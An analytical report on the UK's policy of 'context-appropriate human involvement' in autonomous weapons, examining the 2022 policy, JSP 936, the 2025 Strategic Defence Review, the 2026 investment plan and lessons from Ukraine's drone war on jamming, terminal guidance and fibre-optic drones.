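# British commitments on human involvement in weapons after Ukraine's drone war and the 2025 Strategic Defence Review

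## What has the UK promised about human involvement in weapons?

Since June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that can identify, select and attack targets. People must have a part in how such a weapon works, but their role depends on the weapon and where it operates. Since 2025, the ministry has been buying drones in large numbers and building a network to find and strike targets faster, drawing on Ukraine's war with Russia and on joint work with the United States and Australia. How far these programmes strain the standard depends on its exact wording, which permits more than the phrase "human involvement" might suggest.

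### Weapons, loops and the law of war

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. For example, a drone is autonomous if it patrols a stretch of road and dives at the first vehicle its software classes as a tank. A missile that flies to coordinates a gunner chose is not autonomous in this sense, however sophisticated its guidance, because a person picked the target.

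People who write about such weapons usually describe the human role by its place in a control loop. A person in the loop must approve each attack, while a person on the loop watches the weapon and can stop it. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish warn that this picture may be too simple. Both work at the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, though they wrote as researchers and not to state ministry policy. They list the situations in which nobody can supervise a weapon in real time: jamming or bad conditions cut the radio link, an incoming missile leaves no time to react, one operator has too many machines to follow, or the information is too complex for a person to take in. Control in advance may then be the only feasible kind. People exercise it through operational parameters, which are limits they set on the system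 before or during use, such as an area, a duration or a type of target.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three duties on those who plan and carry out an attack. They must aim only at combatants and military objectives (distinction). They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they foresee (proportionality). They must also do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one (precautions). Each duty requires judgement about a particular place and time. Someone who sets a weapon's parameters and then launches it makes that judgement early, so it can be no better than the forecast of what the weapon will encounter.

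### The 2022 policy

Earlier British assurances covered little, although they sounded firm. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to a House of Lords committee, Christian Enemark pointed out that the government had defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A promise not to build autonomous weapons therefore ruled out only machines controlled by some highly sophisticated future AI, and not the simpler weapons that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had in mind when it adopted a broader definition in 2021. Ministers had also used plainer language. In a Lords debate in November 2021, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill*, a peer recalled that the government had said in February that British weapons "will always be under human control". The peer had heard from colleagues that the language had since gone backwards,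 and found this very concerning.

The current wording of the UK's commitment dates from June 2022, when the Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its policy statement on military AI. The ministry did not rule out putting AI into weapons, but it said there must be "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets".

In the next sentence, the ministry wrote that involvement "could mean" either real-time supervision of the weapon by a person or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". The first option covers a person in or on the loop, while the second needs nobody in the loop once the weapon is running. An officer who fixes the area, the time and the permitted targets, then lets the weapon choose among whatever it finds there, has exercised control under the second option. Because the ministry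 wrote "could", the two options are examples, and it did not promise that it would always use one of them.

To explain why it wanted the second option, the ministry described a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, where a defensive system may have to detect the threat and open fire faster than any human could react. Real-time supervision would then mean losing the ship. The example is persuasive, but it is an easy case because the system fires at missiles rather than people, and there are usually few civilians in the sea around a warship. The ministry did not limit parameter-setting to such cases, and undertook to consider the right degree of autonomy and type of control case by case.

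In an annex on lethal autonomous weapon systems, the ministry wrote that AI could lead to weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement, and called this unacceptable. It said the UK had no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and "no intention of developing them". It also opposed anyone creating or using systems that lack "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", and said that no degree of autonomy removes human responsibility. The ministry's AI ethics panel advised on the ethical principles in the same document but had no part in making the policy on these weapons.

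The assurance depends on what "fully" means. The annex does not define the word separately, but the government did in 2024, in the United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. It defined fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. The assurance therefore repeats the first promise in words that a listener may take for something stronger. In an older ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, the government denied having any "fully autonomous" weapons and then described what it would ensure "when deploying autonomous weapon systems".

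Ministers have been asked to promise more. In 2023 the Conservative MP Theresa Villiers asked the defence minister James Cartlidge to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control and never operate autonomously. Forces News reported in *UK has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapon systems* that he replied with the 2022 wording and the assurance, but did not adopt her phrase.

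### The reply to the Lords and the rules of 2024

When the policy came out, the ministry had not yet worked out what its central phrase meant in practice. In September 2022, Baroness Goldie said for the government that officials were exploring how to deliver the policy, and that this would include "further elaboration" of the concept (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). That elaboration came in 2024, partly because a House of Lords committee had pressed for it.

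That committee reported in December 2023 and asked the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons. It proposed to call a weapon fully autonomous if, once activated, it can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator", and partially autonomous if it has some decision-making autonomy in these functions. The government refused in its February 2024 reply, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

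The government gave two reasons. The first was diplomatic. It argued that campaigners and some states tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning whatever falls under it, and it saw this as a threat to British defence interests at a time of Russian aggression. The second reason explains how the whole policy works. The committee's definition is based on what a weapon could do at one moment in its life, whereas the government wanted to consider all the controls around the weapon, including those that stop it from using its abilities.

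Suppose a soldier releases a drone over a marked square of open country for twenty minutes, with software that will attack only armoured vehicles. The drone is fully autonomous under the committee's definition, because nobody intervenes after launch. It is not fully autonomous under the government's definition, provided that the limits on area, time and target together amount to human involvement appropriate to that setting. The same limits might not be enough over a town, so the same drone could count as fully autonomous there. The government has similarly said that a fight at sea or a fast air-defence system might warrant more autonomy than a complex urban environment.

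The reply also explains both halves of the phrase. "Context" covers the purpose of use, the physical and digital environment, the likely threats, the risks in the system's behaviour and the applicable regulations. "Human involvement" means the many points in a system's life at which authorised, qualified and experienced people use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" what it does. These points come before use, in testing and operator training; during use, in the targeting process and in setting and monitoring parameters; and after use, in investigations and software updates.

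This is reasonable. A well-trained operator has little control over a badly tested weapon, and a person who must press a button without understanding what the software has shown adds very little. But the UK Government did not state whether extensive human involvement early on can make up for very little at the moment of attack. If it can, a weapon could meet the standard chiefly through the work of engineers and trainers. The UK partly ruled out that reading in its UN submission, which states that the lifecycle approach does not shift command accountability to developers, and that operators and commanders are accountable once a system is deployed. This establishes who is accountable for a strike, but not how much they must be able to influence it.

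The submission contains the firmest version of the commitment. The government told the UN that context-appropriate involvement "must result in meaningful human control" sufficient to meet British policy, ethical principles and the law of armed conflict. Campaigners popularised the phrase "meaningful human control", which means that people must keep real control over the use of force. In 2022 the ministry had used "meaningful" only in its annex, to describe "involvement". By 2024 the government was treating meaningful control as the result that involvement must produce.

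The same link appears in JSP 936, the internal rules for military AI that the UK Ministry of Defence published in November 2024 as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. According to the cover note, policy is "grounded in the importance of meaningful human control", which people exercise through context-appropriate involvement. For every agreed use of a system, staff must set out where human involvement takes place and who is ultimately responsible, and they must review this when the use changes. They must also define the setting in which the AI will operate and put measures in place to bound its behaviour. These bounds "may be geospatial, temporal, or functional".

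JSP 936 uses "must" only for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice, so "must" here means the system has to have some limit. The project decides which limit to set and how tight to make it, subject to an approval procedure that sends the riskiest cases to senior officials or ministers.

### What the words leave open

No British text sets a minimum form of human involvement or limits how long a weapon may search for targets, how large an area it may search, or how many weapons one person may oversee. Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, an immediate reaction in 2022 from British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, welcomed the admission that some weapons would be unacceptable and the end of the old definition about higher-level intent, but objected that context-appropriate involvement "could mean almost anything". The campaigners particularly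 wanted humans to control how long and where a weapon operates, and to understand its target profile, the pattern that triggers it to apply force.

JSP 936 has since addressed part of that complaint. Staff must now set limits on the system and make sure that those who work with it understand it well enough to use it responsibly. The complaint about thresholds still holds. The government argues that a single figure would be wrong nearly everywhere. Ten minutes of free searching, for example, might be needlessly strict over an empty ocean and far too loose over a market town. This is a good argument against one number for all weapons, but a weaker one against publishing separate limits for separate settings, which the texts do not do either.

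The UK's commitments do not rule out any class of weapon. The ministry says in JSP 936 that it cannot list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because compliance depends on how a system does something and not on what it does. It concedes that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that designers could make a given concept comply. The commitments also treat weapons that target people no differently from other weapons. The ICRC and the campaigners have urged states to reject autonomous systems that apply force directly to people, and Article 36 observed that the 2022 policy gave no sign that the UK saw any particular difficulty with such systems.

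The key sentence also does not cover decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets for a person to decide on. Such software may identify and select targets, but it does not attack them. The promise about weapons therefore does not, on its face, apply when a person formally makes the decision but software has done nearly all the analysis. Decision-support systems still come under JSP 936, and the ministry acknowledged in 2022 that sorting and filtering information for decision-makers can complicate human control.

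The 2022 document is a policy statement and JSP 936 is a set of departmental rules, so a government could rewrite either without a vote in Parliament. The cover note to JSP 936 describes much of it as an "aiming point or ideal end state". Where an AI application cannot meet a requirement, staff may tailor the rules if they assess and manage the added risk. Both documents belong to the Ministry of Defence, and a witness told the Lords committee that the government is more than that ministry and that forces can use weapons outside armed conflict. The witness found the new phrase constructive, but thought the work of establishing what it means "has yet to be done".

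Unlike the policy, the law of armed conflict binds the UK. The government maintains that its commitment derives from international law and that existing law has no gap on autonomy. If that is right, a government that abandoned the policy would still have to observe distinction, proportionality and precautions in every attack. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy lists the core principles as distinction, necessity, humanity and proportionality, but omits precautions. The omission has no legal effect, but it is curious because precautions include the duty to call off an attack that has gone wrong, which makes them the hardest of the three to reconcile with a weapon that nobody can recall.

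### Changed, stretched or breached

A government can depart from a commitment like this by changing its text, interpreting the same words to require less, or breaching it.

Changes to the text are the easiest to detect, because readers can compare versions. A new policy or a new edition of JSP 936 might replace "must" with "should", drop "meaningful", or cover fewer weapons. The fair baseline is the 2024 wording, which is firmer than that of 2022. The ministry undertook to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 edition was due by November 2026. An article written after September 2025 on The Cove, an Australian Army website, still treated that edition and the 2022 policy as the British standard. In April 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard repeated the rule in a written answer, which Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026) reproduces. Some changes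 would not be visible to the public, because the public edition of JSP 936 replaces references to other internal policies with a placeholder, and the ministry first issued its preliminary guidance on the rules only to its own staff.

Stretching is harder to establish. A move from real-time supervision to preset parameters does not prove it, because the ministry has allowed for both since 2022. Proof would have to show that less is now required of the people around a similar weapon in a similar setting. Boardman and McNeish describe six dimensions of human control, developed by a NATO team, that could be used to compare the two cases: the person's freedom to choose among courses of action, ability to affect what the system does, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and capacity to predict how it will behave. A fall in several of these, with nothing to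 make up for it, would be evidence of stretching. Examples would be wider search areas without better target recognition, more drones for each operator without better displays, or approvals so quick that nobody could have looked at the evidence. In the extreme case, which diplomats have begun to call nominal human control, a person is present mainly to satisfy the policy and has little or no real influence on the outcome. The main obstacle to proof is that the policy texts do not record what the ministry considered appropriate for any particular weapon in 2022, so outsiders will often have no baseline for comparison.

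The UK would breach its commitment if it owned a weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets without context-appropriate human involvement, or with involvement too limited for meaningful control. Developing one would be enough, because the UK has said it does not intend to develop or own such weapons. Evidence of a breach might be a system put into use with no limits on its behaviour, a weapon that commanders moved from open country into a city without anyone reconsidering the controls, or a project whose staff could not show where humans were involved or who was responsible. A weapon choosing its own target after launch would not be enough on its own to show a breach. Nor would an unlawful strike, because a person can order one while fully controlling the weapon.

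## What did the 2025 Strategic Defence Review and the 2026 investment plan order?

The UK Government published *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* on 2 June 2025 and accepted all 62 of its recommendations. The politician Lord Robertson, the retired general Sir Richard Barrons and the foreign policy expert Fiona Hill, all from outside the ministry, led the review. Ministers promised a costed plan for that autumn, but the Government did not publish *The Defence Investment Plan* until 30 June 2026. The reviewers chose the direction and the plan funded it, so the two documents show which weapons the 2022 promise will have to cover.

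### What the reviewers recommended

The Strategic Defence Review described a shift towards autonomy and AI as "an immediate priority" for the conventional (non-nuclear) forces. It called for large numbers of uncrewed and autonomous systems to be in service within five years. The reasons it gave were accuracy, lethality and low cost, all drawn from Ukraine's experience, which the next section examines.

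Each service would combine crewed and uncrewed equipment. The Royal Navy's aircraft carriers would launch autonomous aircraft and single-use drones as well as F-35B jets, and its frigates would work with drones on, above and under the water to hunt submarines. The Royal Air Force would fly a new crewed fighter alongside "autonomous collaborative platforms", uncrewed aircraft for tasks such as air defence, strike and jamming. The Army would adopt "recce-strike", a way of fighting that links drones and other sensors to artillery, missiles and attack drones so that soldiers can find and hit an enemy further away.

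The reviewers also recommended that the Army seek a ten-fold increase in lethality compared with a conventional armoured brigade. In the foreword, ministers turned this aim into a promise that they "will create a British Army which is 10x more lethal". They repeated it in the 2026 plan, with over £20bn behind it, but gave no method for measuring the increase. An army can become more lethal through longer-range missiles, larger stocks of shells and better radios, among other things, so the goal does not require any weapon to choose its own targets. It does, however, create an incentive for anything that shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it.

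The Strategic Defence Review said the ministry should spend at least 10% of its equipment procurement budget on novel technologies each year. According to the UK Government, the share will be 12% in 2026/27 and will reach 16%, worth £3.2bn, in 2029/30. However, the largest category in the first year is "Other", at £910m. Without it, the share would be below the 10% target, at roughly 7% in 2026/27 and 8% the year after.

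The breakdown also shows spending under "AI and autonomy" rising from £380m to £1.3bn over the four years, while spending under "uncrewed systems" falls from £330m to £160m. The government does not define these categories, so the figures need some caution. They suggest that the growth is more in software that lets machines act for themselves than in the machines, and the promise on human involvement is about that software.

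### The 20-40-40 mix

The 2025 Strategic Defence Review's chapter on land forces said the Army was likely to need a "20-40-40" mix. Crewed platforms, such as tanks and attack helicopters, would make up 20%. They would "control" the next 40%, reusable platforms such as drones that survive repeated missions. The last 40% would be single-use "consumables": shells, rockets, missiles and one-way attack drones.

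The reviewers did not say in that chapter what the percentages measure. If they are a count, each crewed vehicle would have two reusable drones and two consumables. That cannot be the intention, since a single howitzer may fire more than two shells in a minute. They more plausibly measure shares of spending or fighting power, which implies far more weapons for each soldier.

To illustrate with invented prices, suppose a crewed vehicle costs £5m, a reusable drone £50,000 and a one-way drone £5,000. If the Army split its money 20-40-40 among them, it would buy 200 reusable drones and 2,000 one-way drones for every vehicle. Soldiers would keep most of these drones in a stockpile and use them up over weeks of fighting, so we cannot infer from the mix how many weapons one person would supervise at a given moment. But the number of weapons would grow much faster than the number of people.

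The number of soldiers will hardly grow. The reviewers recommended at least 73,000 regulars, and the government hopes to have 76,000 between 2030 and 2035. *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, describes technology as partly compensating for reduced numbers by adding firepower and linking forces together. If machines are meant to make up for missing soldiers, the Army cannot assign an extra soldier to watch each new machine.

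The mix is well known but has less authority than that might suggest. The reviewers called it "likely to be necessary" but left it out of their numbered recommendations for the Army, and ministers formally accepted only the numbered recommendations. In the 2026 plan, ministers kept the three categories, renamed them "survivable", "attritable" and "consumable", and dropped the percentages.

### Following the money

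In June 2025, the government announced more than £4bn for autonomous systems during the current Parliament and nearly £1bn more for directed energy weapons such as lasers (*Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*). An official two-page summary from the same month, *The Strategic Defence Review 2025 two pager*, which the Scottish reservist and cadet association HRFCA put online, promised "doubling investment in autonomous systems this Parliament". The matching sentence in the full review, as updated on 8 July 2025, does not include the word "doubling".

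By June 2026 the figure was "over £5bn", for the four financial years to 2029/30. The two announcements cover different periods and may count different things, so the £1bn difference does not necessarily represent new money.

The £5bn is under 2% of the £298bn that the ministry expects to spend over those years. The Typhoon, a crewed fighter, will receive £5.4bn, and the programme to develop its crewed successor with Italy and Japan will receive £8.6bn. British forces in 2030 will therefore still consist mainly of crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft. But small drones are cheap, so they can make up a large share of the weapons bought with a modest share of the budget. The £5bn includes £370m for ASGARD, the Army's targeting project, but not the Digital Targeting Web, which has its own budget line of £1.8bn.

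The table lists the main autonomous programmes in the UK Government plan.

| Programme | Budget to 2029/30 | What ministers expect from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Navy fleet | At least £1.3bn | First large autonomous vessels in service by 2030, including a prototype missile vessel and extra-large underwater craft |
| Autonomous mine hunting | £1.1bn | Next phase of a joint programme with France |
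| Land Lethality Pipeline | £400m | Cheap, expendable autonomous systems and weapons for the Army, commandos and special forces |
| Project CORVUS | £310m of new money | Up to 24 surveillance drones by 2029 |
| Uncrewed Systems Centre | £310m | Common standards, data and assurance methods for all three services |
| Collaborative combat aircraft | £300m | A demonstrator of an autonomous jet, flying "by at least 2030" |
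| Carrier drones (PANTHEON and VANQUISH) | Almost £250m | First steps towards a mixed carrier air wing, with trials of jet-powered drones |
| Project NYX | £220m | Up to 24 armed autonomous drones by 2030, to fly with Apache attack helicopters |
| One-way attack drones | At least £210m | Low-cost, long-range weapons for all three services |
| Uncrewed ground vehicles | £150m | A start on development and production |

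Much of this money has little to do with the promise about weapons. Mine hunting, surveillance drones, the Uncrewed Systems Centre and a further £230m for protecting seabed cables and pipelines come to nearly £2bn. The items plainly for weapons (NYX, the one-way drones and the Land Lethality Pipeline) come to about £830m. The £1.3bn for the naval fleet covers both vessels that carry missiles and vessels that carry only sensors, but ministers did not say how much is for each.

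Project NYX is the clearest test of the promise. Ministers describe the aircraft as armed and autonomous, and count it among the replacements for the Army's crewed Wildcat reconnaissance helicopters, which will begin to retire in 2027. "Autonomous" could mean only that the drone flies itself to an area and holds its position while a person in the Apache approves each shot, or that it searches for targets and attacks them within limits someone set beforehand. The 2022 policy allows either in principle, and the plan does not specify which the Army wants.

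The naval programme is closer to the case the ministry has always found easiest to justify. From the early 2030s, ministers want uncrewed missile and radar vessels to protect groups of warships from air attack. A new Common Combat Vessel would connect and control them. Like the ship in the ministry's 2022 example, the new system might have to fire faster than a person could react. Its launchers would be on separate vessels, so control would depend on the links between those vessels.

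### What is funded and what is hoped for

Ministers have budgeted for everything in the table, but that does not mean they have ordered it. In the notes at the end of the plan, they call the figures "indicative" rather than binding commitments, and reserve the right to defer, reshape or cancel any programme. "Up to 24" NYX drones is a maximum, so delivering a dozen to the Army would still be consistent with the plan.

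The programmes are also at very different stages. Soldiers in Estonia already use the first version of ASGARD. The Uncrewed Systems Centre, which the reviewers wanted to begin work by February 2026, has opened in Swindon. NYX and CORVUS have a sum of money, a maximum number and a date. The autonomous jet has money for a demonstrator but no date for entering service. The ground vehicles have only enough money to begin.

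Beyond 2030, the plan mostly sets out ambitions. Ministers hope to give every combat air squadron an autonomous capability, build at least six Common Combat Vessels and make autonomous systems "ubiquitous" in land warfare. They give minimum sums for 2030 to 2035, such as £36bn for the land forces, but have deliberately left spending in those years unallocated so that the ministry can buy technology that does not exist yet. This is sensible when drones change every few months. But because the most autonomous British weapons of the 2030s have not been designed, nobody can yet say how much human involvement they will have.

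John Healey signed the review's foreword as Defence Secretary. A year later his successor, Dan Jarvis, signed the plan's foreword and presented the plan as the means of carrying out the review. Future ministers will have to tell Parliament each year what they have changed, with the first report due by July 2027.

### What the texts tell us about human control

The 2025 Strategic Defence Review and the 2026 investment plan discuss human control of weapons only in a few scattered remarks, most of which are mainly about other subjects.

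In its opening chapter, the 2025 Strategic Defence Review describes modern war as a matter of networks, "with military systems making decisions at machine-speed". Taken literally, this means that machines make the decisions, and the review does not add that a person must approve or limit them. Its account of ASGARD is more careful. There, AI will provide "machine-speed decision support", which implies that somebody else decides. It is hard to know whether the reviewers intended the difference, and the first statement may be loose drafting.

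The 2025 Strategic Defence Review describes the Digital Targeting Web as a link between "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors", which disable or destroy the target. The review does not define "deciders", and neither did the government when it repeated the word in 2026. The word suggests people, and in the Army's case the deciders probably are.

The Strategic Defence Review's chapter on air power says that a crewed combat aircraft will stay at the centre of the system until AI and autonomy "reach the necessary levels of capability and trust". The pilot's place therefore depends on how good the technology is, and the passage does not suggest that some decisions should stay with people however good it becomes. But the passage is about having a pilot on board, which the British standard has never required. Someone on the ground could still approve an attack by an uncrewed jet or set its limits.

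The reviewers raise ethics when they discuss other countries, warning that technology is outpacing regulation and that the UK's competitors "are unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". They assume that such standards exist and that the UK follows them, but do not go on to say what they are.

The reviewers make their case for autonomous systems in the chapters on warfighting and on the sea, land and air forces. The main text of those chapters does not use the phrases "context-appropriate human involvement" or "meaningful human control". The chapters also do not mention the 2022 policy, JSP 936 or an attacker's duties under the law of armed conflict.

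The 2026 plan refers directly to responsible AI only once. In the section on AI, the UK Government promises to "set out clear policy frameworks" for dependable AI and the responsible use of AI, which it calls critical to keeping the trust of its people, government and society. It gives no date. The ministry already has rules on dependable AI in JSP 936. The new frameworks might explain, add to or replace those rules, and a replacement could change the text of the commitment.

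Elsewhere in the plan, ministers present people as users of AI who need to act faster. An £80m Army programme will help commanders "make faster and better decisions". A £100m taskforce will work on projects including swarms of AI-enabled machines. Ministers also praise Proteus, an experimental uncrewed helicopter designed to hunt submarines, for its ability to "make decisions, and act independently". They do not say which decisions they mean, and the description could apply equally to detecting obstacles and choosing a route or to choosing a target. They do not explain anywhere in the plan what people must do before an autonomous weapon attacks, or mention the law that governs such attacks.

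### Taken for granted, or no longer a priority?

There may be an innocent explanation for how little the two documents contain on this subject. The review was meant to decide what forces the UK needs, and the plan was meant to fund them. In Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025), a member of the review team described the review's central idea as a radical shift in how the UK organises itself to find, buy and use technology. Reviewers focused on that might reasonably have left the rules on using force to the documents that already contain them.

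The absence of the law of armed conflict supports this explanation, since nobody would infer from it that British forces may now ignore that law. The policy on human involvement also remained in place after the review. Luke Pollard restated it to Parliament in April 2026, ten months after the review and two months before the plan. The government would have had no reason to restate the policy if it had dropped it.

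But the reviewers did restate existing policy when they thought it important enough. They wrote that "UK nuclear policy remains unchanged" and set it out in a box, including the rule that only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, so that political control "is maintained at all times". Nuclear weapons are a special case, and a government has good reason to repeat its policy on them to enemies and allies. Still, the reviewers could easily have added one sentence confirming the 2022 policy beside their recommendation to make autonomy an immediate priority.

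The reviewers asked the ministry to track the lethality of the armed forces, productivity and the economic effect of defence spending. They also listed six measures for the yearly evaluation of the new force, including how quickly it exploits new technology and its "speed of decision-making". RUSI fairly credits the reviewers with wanting better decisions as well as quicker ones, but none of the six measures covers the quality of decisions or whether people understand the systems that inform them.

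In the 2026 investment plan, ministers assessed every investment against five criteria for economic growth: research, frontier industries, competition, skills and benefit to the regions. They reported the results for individual projects, describing ASGARD, for example, as "a pro-growth investment" with export potential. They did not explain where people are involved in ASGARD's decisions about targets. JSP 936 requires staff to work that out for every agreed use of a system, so the ministry may well have done the analysis without publishing it.

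On balance, the first explanation is right about the status of the policy. Leaving a commitment out of a spending document does not repeal it, and nothing in the plan requires a weapon that would breach it. But the commitment now gets less attention relative to other goals, because officials have targets with numbers or dates for lethality, novel technology and drone delivery, and will have to report on speed, but have no comparable target for human involvement. The lack of a target does not itself lower the standard, but it makes a lower standard more likely wherever a project is late and the careful option is slower. For Project NYX, the plan gives the budget, the maximum number of drones and the delivery deadline. The project's manager has to look in JSP 936 for what a person must do before one of the drones fires, and JSP 936 largely leaves that to the project.

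## What has Ukraine's drone war shown about the need for autonomy?

According to Ward's *UK military to deploy AI-driven drones and robots in battlefield role*, Ukraine's experience heavily influenced the British decision to adopt uncrewed systems faster. The war gives armies strong reasons to let software take over part of an attack. Most of these reasons apply to the last stretch of a drone's flight, after a person has chosen the target, and the case for letting software choose the target is weaker.

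### How jamming leads to terminal guidance

Most attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that carry an explosive charge. The pilot wears goggles showing the view from the drone's camera and steers the drone into the target by radio. The pilot needs two signals, one carrying commands to the drone and one carrying video back.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so jamming tends to succeed late in the flight. Suppose the pilot is 10km from a truck carrying a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. Halfway to the truck, the drone receives the commands and the noise at equal strength. At 100m from the truck, the noise is nearly 10,000 times stronger. Trees and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone drops towards the ground.

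Early jammers were too big for most vehicles. *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), describes how jammers shrank during 2023 from several tonnes to between 1kg and 30kg. A drone's target may well now carry its own jammer.

Terminal guidance lets a drone steer itself through the last part of an attack. While the link still works, the pilot marks a vehicle or a dugout on the video. The software stores what it looks like, searches for the same pattern in each new frame and steers towards it, so the drone can hit the target even if the pilot loses the video. Russian forces intercepted the video feed of a Ukrainian drone using terminal guidance, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes how it locked on and continued its attack after losing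 the signal.

By summer 2025 the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had a version of terminal guidance that could lock on to a target from 2km away. A drone flying at 100km/h takes more than a minute to cover that distance, which is long enough for someone to walk up to the target. A person has still chosen what to attack, so terminal guidance alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon. It is harder to say whether the drone meets Britain's commitment on human involvement once the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

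Jamming also disrupts satellite navigation. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, the accuracy of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, fell from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026) describes one remedy, which Ukrainian special forces use on their best medium-range drones. If the drone loses contact with its operator, it matches the terrain below against stored data to stay on course. Navigating autonomously in this way does not require the drone to choose a target.

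### Too few pilots and too little time

An FPV pilot normally steers one drone at a time and can do nothing else while flying it. Ukrainian companies built more than two million FPV drones in 2024, or about 5,500 a day. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukraine's biggest lesson has been to train people early, because there is no way to shorten the training. Pilots are also targets. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, relayed Ukrainian military reports from early 2026 that Russian forces near Kostyantynivka were hunting drone operators. Software that handles the hardest part of the flight makes each pilot more productive and lets less experienced pilots hit targets.

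Air defence is mainly a problem of speed. Russia sends hundreds of drones and scores of missiles and guided bombs into Ukraine in a single night. Many of the drones are Shaheds, which fly long distances and explode at their target. Ukraine cannot afford to fire an expensive missile at each one, so its forces also ram them with cheap interceptor drones. If an interceptor and a Shahed approach each other at a combined 400km/h, the gap shrinks by about 110m every second, so a quarter-second video delay puts the pilot's aim out by nearly 30m. Steering by software on the interceptor avoids that delay.

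Euromaidan Press reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, expects Russia to use more jet-powered Shaheds, which are faster. He also said that Ukrainian defences of all kinds had stopped nearly 95% of the Shaheds in one recent attack. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, also gives a figure of 95%, but as the highest success rate for interceptors with AI assistance. That figure comes from a photo caption that does not explain how the rate was measured.

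Intercepting drones is the strongest and least troubling case for autonomy in this war. A Shahed has nobody on board and is usually easy to tell apart from anything civilian, although its wreckage can fall on people. Like the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 example of a ship under missile attack, this case is little help in judging a drone that looks for people or vehicles on the ground.

### What the figures are worth

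Kostiuk and colleagues write that drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and over 70–80% by 2025. Their source is a November 2025 interview with one officer, Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands a platoon that controls uncrewed systems. He is well placed to judge his own part of the front but is unlikely to have counts for all of it.

Beskrestnov reported in 2025 that first-person-view (FPV) drone attacks along roads caused 70% of injuries to Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. The Institute for the Study of War traced that figure to one unnamed medical facility near Pokrovsk. Russian drones were hunting vehicles on the supply roads there, so the share may have been lower elsewhere. The figure would also exclude people who died before reaching the facility.

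DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, attributed 80% of all destroyed enemy targets to drones. This figure has a better basis because Ukrainian officials verify strikes and award points that units can spend on new equipment. However, the points scheme exists for drone units, so it may count their successes more completely than artillery's.

The three figures measure different things, but together they indicate that drones probably cause most losses at the front. People chose the targets of nearly all those drones, so the figures are not evidence that autonomy is needed.

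The evidence on jamming is much thinner. The figure in the headline of EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks* has no clear date or method. Any such figure would also go out of date quickly, since Kostiuk and colleagues warn that tactical lessons on drones and jamming can expire within weeks.

The figures on hit rates come mostly from the promotion of particular products. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, makes a terminal-guidance module that costs about $50 and reportedly raises the success rate of strikes by up to four times. Bumblebee, an AI-guided quadcopter from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, reportedly makes direct hits more than 70% of the time. Neither figure comes with the number of attacks or a definition of failure. A fair test would compare similar crews attacking similar targets under the same jamming, with and without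 the software. However, Kostiuk and colleagues report that even modest aiming software improved hit rates against moving vehicles and dug-in positions in 2024.

If an FPV drone costs $400, a $50 terminal guidance module adds an eighth to the price, so it lowers the cost per hit if it increases hits by more than an eighth. Commanders therefore have good reason to buy the module even if its makers exaggerate heavily and the improvement is far less than fourfold.

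### Keeping a person in control

Fibre-optic cable is the best alternative for an army that wants to keep its pilots in control. Commands and video travel along a thin cable that the drone unrolls as it flies, so there is no radio link for the enemy to jam or detect. The pilot can fly the drone through a trench or inside a building and still see clearly until impact. Fibre-optic drones are therefore better for judging a target than ordinary radio drones, and much better than drones that finish the attack alone.

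Ukraine began experimenting with cable-controlled drones in 2022 but struggled to make them in quantity, and Russia increased production from November 2024. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones used cable by April 2026, but does not explain how it reached these numbers. If they are roughly right, cable is common, but most drones still do not use it.

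The drawbacks of fibre-optic cable explain why demand for terminal guidance continues. The cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to fly, and Russian models normally reach only 10–25km, though a few reports mention 50km or even 65km. Kostiuk and colleagues write in their summary that fibre-optic drones made the contest between drones and jammers "obsolete", but later say only that the cable has "partially neutralized" jamming equipment. The second description fits better with the continuing demand. Cable also doesn't ease the shortage of pilots, because somebody still has to fly each drone.

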